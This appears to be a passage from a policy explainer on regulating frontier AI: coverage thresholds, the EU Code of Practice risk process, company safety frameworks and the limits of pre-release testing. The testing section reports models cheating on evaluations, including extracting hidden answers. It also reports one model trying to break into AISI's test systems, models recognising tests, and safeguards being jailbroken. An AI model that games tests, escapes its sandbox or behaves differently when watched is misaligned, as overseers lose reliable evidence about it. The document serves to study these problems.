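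One possible repair is to count both. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of two logarithms:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute while running)

Here a and b are weights, and a tenfold increase in either kind of compute adds a fixed amount to the score. But the second term depends on the user. A developer can estimate its training compute in advance, but a wealthy customer may run the model a thousand times longer than the developer did in its tests. A law would have to assume some compute budget for users, and they could exceed it.

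A model that does little harm in a chat window may do much more harm once it has a web browser, a memory and a place to run code. A developer can also set dozens or hundreds of small models to work on parts of one task. Each might fall below the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that the group is less dangerous than one large model.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, explains that an outside company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties in the EU only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 33 times the compute of a 1% fine-tune (1.8 × 10^23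 FLOP). Yet a small fine-tune on the right data could teach a model a dangerous skill or remove its refusals.

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's ability. The Commission does not count the computation that went into the larger model toward the smaller model's total. It treats a company's later work on its own model as part of the same model, which may bring some distilled versions under the law, but a rival that distils the model starts its count near zero. An early version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. Legislators removed the clause, and CSIS thinks they probably realized that it would not cover small, powerful models made with other techniques.

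Compute still works as a first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using it to pick out models that need a closer look, but advises against using it to decide which models may go ahead.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they stress that the amount is only an illustration.

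They argue first that companies change more slowly than models. Legislators can tell which companies spend billions on AI even if they can't follow a new training method. American law already regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions, because their products change quickly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve drugs one by one, but nothing a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory makes that drug more dangerous.

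Many of the risks also lie outside any single model. A company may fail to protect an algorithmic secret that would let a foreign government build a powerful model, or fail to notice an employee who sabotages its security systems. It may have one model that is a skilled agent but lacks knowledge of pathogens, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Testing each model separately could miss what the two can do together.

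The third argument is that a company-based rule is easier to draft. Under a model-based rule, someone has to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. A company-based rule could instead have the developer report at regular intervals on any major new capability it has found, whether in a single model or a combination of models.

Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be easy to spot because so few firms are at the frontier, and courts already have ways to treat related companies as one.

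A harder case is a firm of 30 people with a $20 million budget that uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The billion-dollar rule would not cover this firm. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede the point and say they have no very good answer. If dangerous capabilities spread that widely, they write, governments might consider strict limits on possessing and using powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. They are more confident about spending heavily to make critical infrastructure more resilient.

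Their rule would still give some warning, because a large company will usually reach a dangerous capability first and would have to look for it. Suppose the first training run to reach that capability costs $100 million and the cost falls in step with algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, the same run would cost about $11 million two years later, which the small firm could just afford. If efficiency improves 60-fold each year, the run would cost about $1.7 million after one year. Fine-tuning or distillation could shorten the delay further. The warning might therefore last a year or two, or much less, and it helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

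### Setting the line by capability

The small firm's model is dangerous because of what it can do, so it seems natural for the law to cover models based on their capabilities. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define covered models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and develop a process for updating the definition.

The EU's AI Act already contains a capability test of a kind. It defines the legal category by "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has them. A developer can try to rebut the presumption with benchmark results and other evidence, but it bears the burden of proof and cannot argue that its safeguards have dealt with the risk. Its duties continue while the Commission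 decides.

Under this definition, the threshold rises as the best models improve, which stops the category from filling up with ordinary models. But the small firm's model might not qualify, because it only matches the best models of a year ago. A model that could help someone make a pathogen last year can still do so after ten better models have come out.

A fixed level of danger would avoid that problem but would be hard to use as the first trigger. Duties could not begin before training, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and reliable measurement is difficult even afterwards. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that companies have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings them under the law. A law can weaken that incentive by using compute or spending to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what they must do next.

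### Combined tests and designation

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover a developer that trains models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria every year, and Anthropic accepts that a capability threshold may make sense later. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* describes an earlier Anthropic proposal that relied on company size alone, with a revenue threshold of about $100 million.

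The spending option covers well-funded start-ups that California's $500 million revenue test misses. The "and" in the test narrows coverage, because a company that fails either condition is exempt. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, also uses two conditions but sets a very low threshold for the model. It would apply where a developer has spent more than $5 million of compute on a model and more than $100 million on all its models in the past 12 months. The bill would therefore cover a relatively cheap model only if its developer spends heavily overall.

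The table applies four of these rules to invented cases.

| Case | EU AI Act | California's large-developer duties | $1 billion spending rule | Anthropic's combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company with $20 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI research spending; model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same company's small model, trained separately with 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Only if the Commission designates it | No, although the larger model is covered | Yes | Partly, through the company's general risk reports |
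| Start-up with no revenue and $2 billion in research spending; model at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Firm of 30 people with a $20 million budget; model at 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Only if the Commission designates it | No | No | No |

Only the EU can cover the last case. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It applies criteria listed in an annex to the Act, only one of which concerns compute, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out. That paper also interprets the Act as requiring proof of systemic risk in addition to high capability. The word "impact" may let the Commission designate a dangerous model that is no longer at the frontier. A developer with new reasons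 can request a reassessment after six months.

California considered a weaker approach but left it out of the final version of SB 53. An earlier draft would have required the Attorney General to report to the legislature if smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might be creating substantial catastrophic risk. Covering them would still have required another law.

Designation depends on someone noticing the model, because the small firm has no duty to notify the Commission while the model's training compute stays below 10^25 FLOP. The systemic-risk duties begin only when the Commission tells the firm of the designation, and the firm may already have published the weights by then.

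## How would a developer identify and assess catastrophic risks?

A developer covered by a law has to work out what harm its model could do and decide whether the risk is low enough to go ahead. The EU's Code of Practice sets out a detailed procedure for this in its safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. A company that signs the Code identifies the risks from its model, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

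The company must go through this full cycle at least once before it puts a model on the EU market. It must also run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at points it chooses in advance, such as when training reaches a set amount of compute. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

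### Listing the risks

Four risks go on every signatory's list, whatever the model:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
2. Loss of control over a model.
3. Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
4. Harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Anthropic's list of four risks included automated research in place of manipulation, which is on the Code's list. The Code treats a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of other risks.

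A signatory must also look for risks that are not on the list. It starts from five broad types of harm: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then collects candidate risks from reports of incidents and near misses and from what it knows about similar models. For each one, it considers what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what people give it access to. A model can be dangerous in some of these respects but not others. For example, one model may be able to write attack code but never do so unprompted, while a weaker model with control of a power station may tend to ignore instructions.

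A candidate risk stays on the list only if it meets the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires, among other things, that the harm can spread at scale.

Few companies have promised to search for unknown risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a research non-profit. No company committed to a process for identifying new kinds of risk, and all 12 scored between 0% and 10% on that criterion. Amazon and G42, an Emirati company, came closest by suggesting that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new kinds of risk. The Code, by contrast, requires open-ended tests, in which evaluators explore a model for unexpected behaviour.

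### From a model to a harm

The developer needs a scenario specific enough to test for, because "biological attack" is too vague. The scenario needs to specify who the attackers are, what resources they have, which steps they must complete and where the model would help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, quotes one of Meta's scenarios in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In that scenario, small groups with low or moderate skills can consistently carry out complex laboratory procedures.

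Suppose a plot to release a pathogen has five stages and a group without AI has a 30% chance of getting through each one. If the stages are independent, its chance of completing all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. A model that raises the chance of success at one stage to 60% doubles the group's overall chance, and one that does so at every stage increases it 32-fold, to about 8%. The developer therefore has to test the model at each stage, because a single exam score would not show whether a model that is excellent at planning also helps with the hands-on work, where it might do nothing.

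According to Stelling and colleagues, only Meta and xAI publish concrete scenarios or causal pathways of this kind, and no company publishes probabilities or severities for them.

### Setting thresholds

For each of the four listed risks, a signatory divides the model's possible abilities into measurable tiers, at least one of which the model must not yet have reached. The signatory describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Setting the next tier early helps because the signatory does not yet have a finished product that a strict threshold would hold back.

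The large developers had similar thresholds in their own frameworks before the Code existed. The table uses the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February, and the OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies that METR quoted in December 2025.

| Company | What the thresholds cover | Example: biological weapons | What follows when a model crosses a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
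| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Known types of chemical and biological weapon; novel ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | The company maintains or improves stated protections and reports on the risk; it promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI, version 2 | "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | High: the model helps novices create a known threat. Critical: it lets an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or does all the work itself | High: no deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Critical: safeguards during development too |
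| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Mitigation; METR also finds conditions for halting deployment and development |

OpenAI's policy has the clearest consequence, because a model at the High level stays unreleased until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But OpenAI decides whether they do. The biological thresholds are also hard to measure, because two competent evaluators could watch the same novice use the same model and disagree about whether it had helped "significantly".

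Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks more exact. A model reaches it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant doubling the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. In February the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The February policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Amodei considers cybersecurity the area where the danger is already clearest.

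A company can also delete a threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework and removed them from the final version in August 2025. By then xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

### Testing the model and its safeguards

The developer then tests the model against its scenarios. The tests must try to bring out everything the model can do, because an attacker will try to do the same. The Code requires the developer to compare the risk found this way with the risk once safeguards are in place. Tests can miss some of a model's abilities, so some risk remains even when the results are reassuring.

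Safeguards under the Code include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, blocking harmful requests and answers, and giving access to vetted users first. They must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. For security, each signatory names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, both employees and AI models, and an outside group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. A signatory is exempt from the security duties if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

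It is hard to establish how much a safeguard reduces risk. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological-weapons filters. This is useful evidence of how well Anthropic finds jailbreaks, but it does not show what share of real attackers the filters would stop.

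### Estimating the risk that remains

A signatory must estimate the probability and severity of each risk. The Code accepts a score such as "moderate", a pairing such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of numbers. Numbers can give a false impression of precision, but they make it easier to see which assumption matters most.

Suppose that people around the world attempt a biological catastrophe five times a year, and that without AI each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success:

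5 × 0.002 = 0.01 expected catastrophes a year

That is one a century. A new model then doubles the chance of success to 0.4%:

5 × 0.004 = 0.02

The model has added 0.01 a year. If safeguards remove 90% of the increase, 0.001 remains:

0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011

All these figures are invented, and in practice the 0.2% would be one of the least certain. The next table shows what happens if the true figure is ten times higher or lower.

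| Chance of success without AI | Catastrophes a year without the model | Added by the model, no safeguards | Added by the model, with safeguards | Total with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Even with its safeguards on, the model adds one catastrophe a century under the highest baseline and one every 10,000 years under the lowest. The developer's tests would give the same results in every row, because they measure only the doubling and the 90%. Better testing can't correct an error in the baseline, which depends on intelligence about who is trying to build weapons and how close they get.

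If the model also encouraged twice as many people to try, the unprotected risk would be 10 × 0.004, or 0.04. The risk also depends on other companies' models. If a rival offered an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers could use that one instead, and the total would return to 0.02 however careful the first developer had been.

### How much risk is acceptable

Suppose the limit is 0.005 added catastrophes a year. The model passes on the middle estimate of 0.001 but fails on the highest estimate of 0.01, where the safeguards would have to remove 95% of the increase for it to pass.

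The Code requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that stop working. The developer chooses the size of the margin and must justify it. A tenfold margin would raise 0.001 to 0.01, so the model would fail on the middle estimate too. The choice of margin therefore determines whether the public or the developer bears the consequences of not knowing the baseline.

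Research can narrow the estimate, but it cannot determine whether the limit should be 0.005 or 0.0005. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a limit of 0.005 means accepting 5,000 expected deaths a year from one model. Even if the model would save more lives than that through medical research, as its developer might argue, the people who die may not be the people who benefit, and most will never have agreed to the exchange. Weighing these interests is a political choice, and elected governments have a better claim to make it than a company that profits from the release.

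For now, companies decide how much risk to tolerate, usually without stating the level. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 frameworks below 25% on defining this tolerance, and found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. Under Anthropic's policy, the company explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and its chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. The board and an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if the case depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

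Arguments that a model adds little to the risk other companies already pose need that extra scrutiny. In the example with an unprotected rival, a second company could also remove its safeguards and truthfully claim to have added almost no risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the whole industry.

### Making a safety case

An estimate needs a supporting argument that others can examine. In Britain, nuclear plant operators set out such arguments in safety cases, which they write for each stage of a plant's life, from design to decommissioning. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore oil industry too. Since the 1990s, an offshore operator has needed the regulator to accept its safety case before it can run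 an installation.

The operator of an oil platform has to explain why its own design is safe, which is more demanding than ticking off a general list of equipment. This method is attractive for AI because regulators do not yet know what such a list should contain. But AI developers have much less evidence to draw on than oil engineers, who have decades of data about how often valves fail and how fires spread.

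Stelling and colleagues describe three usual arguments in safety cases for frontier models. The developer can argue that the model is unable to do the dangerous thing, that controls would prevent harm even if it could, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. For the biological example, a case based on controls might look like this:

- Claim: offering the model through a chatbot will add no more than 0.005 biological catastrophes a year.
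- Argument: the model at most doubles an attacker's chance of success, and the safeguards remove at least 95% of the increase. The claim then holds even if the baseline is ten times the middle estimate.
- Evidence: a trial comparing novices with and without the model, attempts by skilled testers to get past the safeguards, a security review, and an outside estimate of how many people attempt such attacks.
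- Conditions that would defeat it: someone publishes a reliable jailbreak, someone steals the weights, a new tool lets the model operate laboratory equipment, or the number of attempts rises sharply.

The last item keeps the case from going out of date unnoticed. Under the Code, a company must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and update its report if one of them occurs.

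Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a real argument of this type, about misalignment, and breaks it into eight claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of how the company trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

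Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but to much less if a single flaw undermines several of them. For example, a model that could recognise tests and behave well during them might have misled both the staff who assessed it and those who assessed its predecessors. Anthropic lists this test awareness among the argument's limitations. Because the company set out its claims separately, a critic can find such a weak point.

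### Deciding and recording

A signatory may proceed with developing, using or selling a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The company records the decision in a report, due to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains how the company reached its decision and whether outsiders influenced it. It also includes all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each test so that officials can check the company's interpretation. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the company has already sent an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The company must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

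The Code also encourages companies to give the job of monitoring risk to an executive who does not run research or products. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a similar role in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. A company received 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed every score.

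| | Overall | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best existing score on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

G42 scored 24% and Meta 21%. Microsoft and Amazon had 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%.

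The bottom row of the table may be the most useful to a legislator. A company that copied the best practice from its rivals' frameworks on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap between this best-practice score and the median is widest in governance, where a company can copy methods from other industries. The best-practice score is lowest for analysis, which suggests that nobody yet has a good method for it.

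The scores measure what companies have written, so a careless company with a detailed document outscores a careful one with a vague document. The researchers checked whether a framework contained a threshold, but not whether the threshold was low enough. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, covers more than the written frameworks and gives Meta only 5%.

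### Anthropic's promise to pause

The study rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach the next level of danger before adequate safeguards were ready, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer commits to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

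Anthropic argues that if one developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards, attackers can use the others' models, and the careful company loses its influence over how the technology develops. The worked example supports this argument. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such arguments, it will delay as needed to match them. Both promises depend on knowledge of rivals' models, which Anthropic admits it will often lack.

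The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments. In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. In November it did so, delaying its next training run. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. But outsiders cannot plan around such a decision, because the company is free to reverse it.

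California's duty to follow a published framework would not necessarily have preserved the original promise. A law that enforces whatever a company writes gives the company a reason to promise less in the document the law covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and it now addresses its statutory duties in documents of that kind. Stelling and colleagues judged the compliance framework less comprehensive than the company's main policy. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls it weaker and objects that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

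Anthropic concludes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers. These third parties would decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

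## How much can testing before release show?

Whoever judges a developer's safety argument will rely heavily on test results, which are often the most concrete evidence in it. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises. The score describes how one version of the model did on those exercises, with the tools and computing power the testers allowed. Before using it to decide anything about a release, a regulator has to make four inferences:

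1. From the score to a capability: the model really has the skill that the testers wanted to measure.
2. From the capability to harm: someone could use that skill to do damage outside the test.
3. From the test setting to every other use: the model would behave the same way for millions of users, some of them hostile.
4. From today's model to the same model later: the result will still hold when people give the model better tools or more computing power.

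Tests of frontier models have problems with both validity and reliability, two standards from social science that Kasirzadeh (2024) applies to this problem in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*. A measure is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if different people who apply it get consistent results.

### From a score to a capability

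METR summarises a model's abilities as a "time horizon", which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

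| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

There is a case for each method, because a model that steals an answer may have been unable to work it out or may have found stealing quicker. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, basing this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. That judgement may well be right, but METR's own measurement did little to support it.

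According to The Decoder, every frontier model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked for cheating tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, sometimes by searching the internet for solutions. When AISI misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. AISI thinks this might have worked against weaker security. Cheating usually makes a score too high, but in this case it also revealed a skill that the task was not designed to measure.

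Scores can be too low as well, because testers run out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's (2026) January set take a person eight hours or more, and METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, relies on six tasks of eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the tasks could not show how much further its abilities went.

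Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may then behave differently. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release as a result. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence of safety if the model recognised the test. AISI now studies test recognition separately. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and examined whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use.

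This makes tests for misalignment hard to interpret. METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed the behaviour and reported it. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection, though it might also simply be a better model. METR says that conventional testing before release cannot settle which explanation is right, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

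### From a capability to harm

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the second inference directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, who worked alone in a physical laboratory over eight weeks on tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and frontier AI models without the usual safety filters, and 76 to use only the internet.

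Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. But the researchers had expected far more people to finish, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, AI reduces the chance of success by about a quarter, and at the high end it more than doubles it. The worked example in the previous section assumed that a model doubled an attacker's chance of success, and this trial can't distinguish an effect of that size from no effect. There was some sign that AI helped, since a larger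 share of the AI group than of the control group completed each step for 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

The trial could understate the danger because its participants were not skilled at using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. It could also overstate the danger, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, while a real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials. Participants mainly used models available in mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

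Tests on a computer found a much larger benefit from the same generation of models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices written and programming problems in biology. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 does not measure how much harder physical work is. But a regulator who had seen only the computer-based result would probably have expected AI to help much more in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

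There is a similar dispute about cybersecurity. Epoch AI describes the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as a forecast of disaster, but it is weaker as evidence of safety. A catastrophe also requires an attacker with a motive, a way into the target and defenders who fail to respond, and any of these could change while the model stays the same.

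### From one setting to every use

Suppose a developer sends a model 300 harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is *p* and each trial is independent, the chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − p)^300

When the failure rate *p* is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%. At the usual 95% level of confidence, 300 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. Over 10 million uses, that rate would mean 100,000 failures.

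The 1% is an upper limit, which can be approximated by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials. The true rate could be zero. But if it were 0.1%, the developer would still see 300 clean trials about 74% of the time, and 10 million uses would produce 10,000 failures.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still compatible | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
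| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

Most of these failures would do no harm, because most people who get a forbidden answer have no plan to use it. But a single failure could lead to a catastrophe if the answer reached someone who would use it. Developers can run huge numbers of automated tests, but tests that reword the same few requests are not independent trials, even if there are 30 million of them.

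An average can also hide large differences between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A regulator could not use its average to predict how it would do on a new task of the same length.

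These calculations assume that real requests resemble the test requests. Attackers break that assumption because they look for failures. Suppose one wording in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who tries 300 wordings at random has a 0.03% chance of finding one that works. An attacker changes the request after each refusal and keeps the changes that bring an answer closer. After finding a wording that works, the attacker can get past the safeguards almost every time, and so can anyone who reads that wording online.

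Developers respond by hiring skilled testers to search as an attacker would. This is much better than random sampling, but the result depends on how good the testers are. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that by December 2025 AISI had found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested. Over several generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works against a model's safety rules in general, had risen from minutes to several hours. This progress should stop many casual users, but a group willing to spend months on a weapon could still put in several hours of expert work.

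Attackers can also repeat an attempt that fails, so a model too unreliable for ordinary work could still be useful as a weapon. If a model completes an attack three times in ten, and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. In practice the chance could be lower, because a failed attempt might alert the defenders.

### From today's model to the same model with better tools

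The fourth inference concerns changes after the test. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its basic cyber tests so that it can compare results over time, and says this limit understates what they can do. It allows up to 100 million in its simulations of whole networks, which it calls cyber ranges, and expects scores would keep rising beyond that. The AISI study *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two of these ranges and found that performance rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in the computation a model used while working, with no plateau.

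The developer may also change the model after it is tested. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model completed one range in three of ten attempts and could not complete the other. By May, AISI had tested a newer version, which completed the first range in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, the rise on the first range could be chance, but the first success on the second makes real improvement more likely. If a regulator had approved "Claude Mythos Preview" in April, the approval would also have covered the newer version, which nobody had tested yet.

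Outsiders can also fine-tune a model or give it new tools. This is one reason *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, calls testing before release necessary but not sufficient. For example, Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology AI tools that appeared after their trial and make fewer errors in designing experiments. Testers can use the best tools available and leave a safety margin, as the EU's Code requires, but they cannot test a model with tools that do not exist yet.

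### Dangers that testing has found

Testing is still useful despite these problems. It has already found dangers that governments needed to know about, for example in AISI's cyber evaluations in 2026.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. But the network had weak security and no active defenders, so AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

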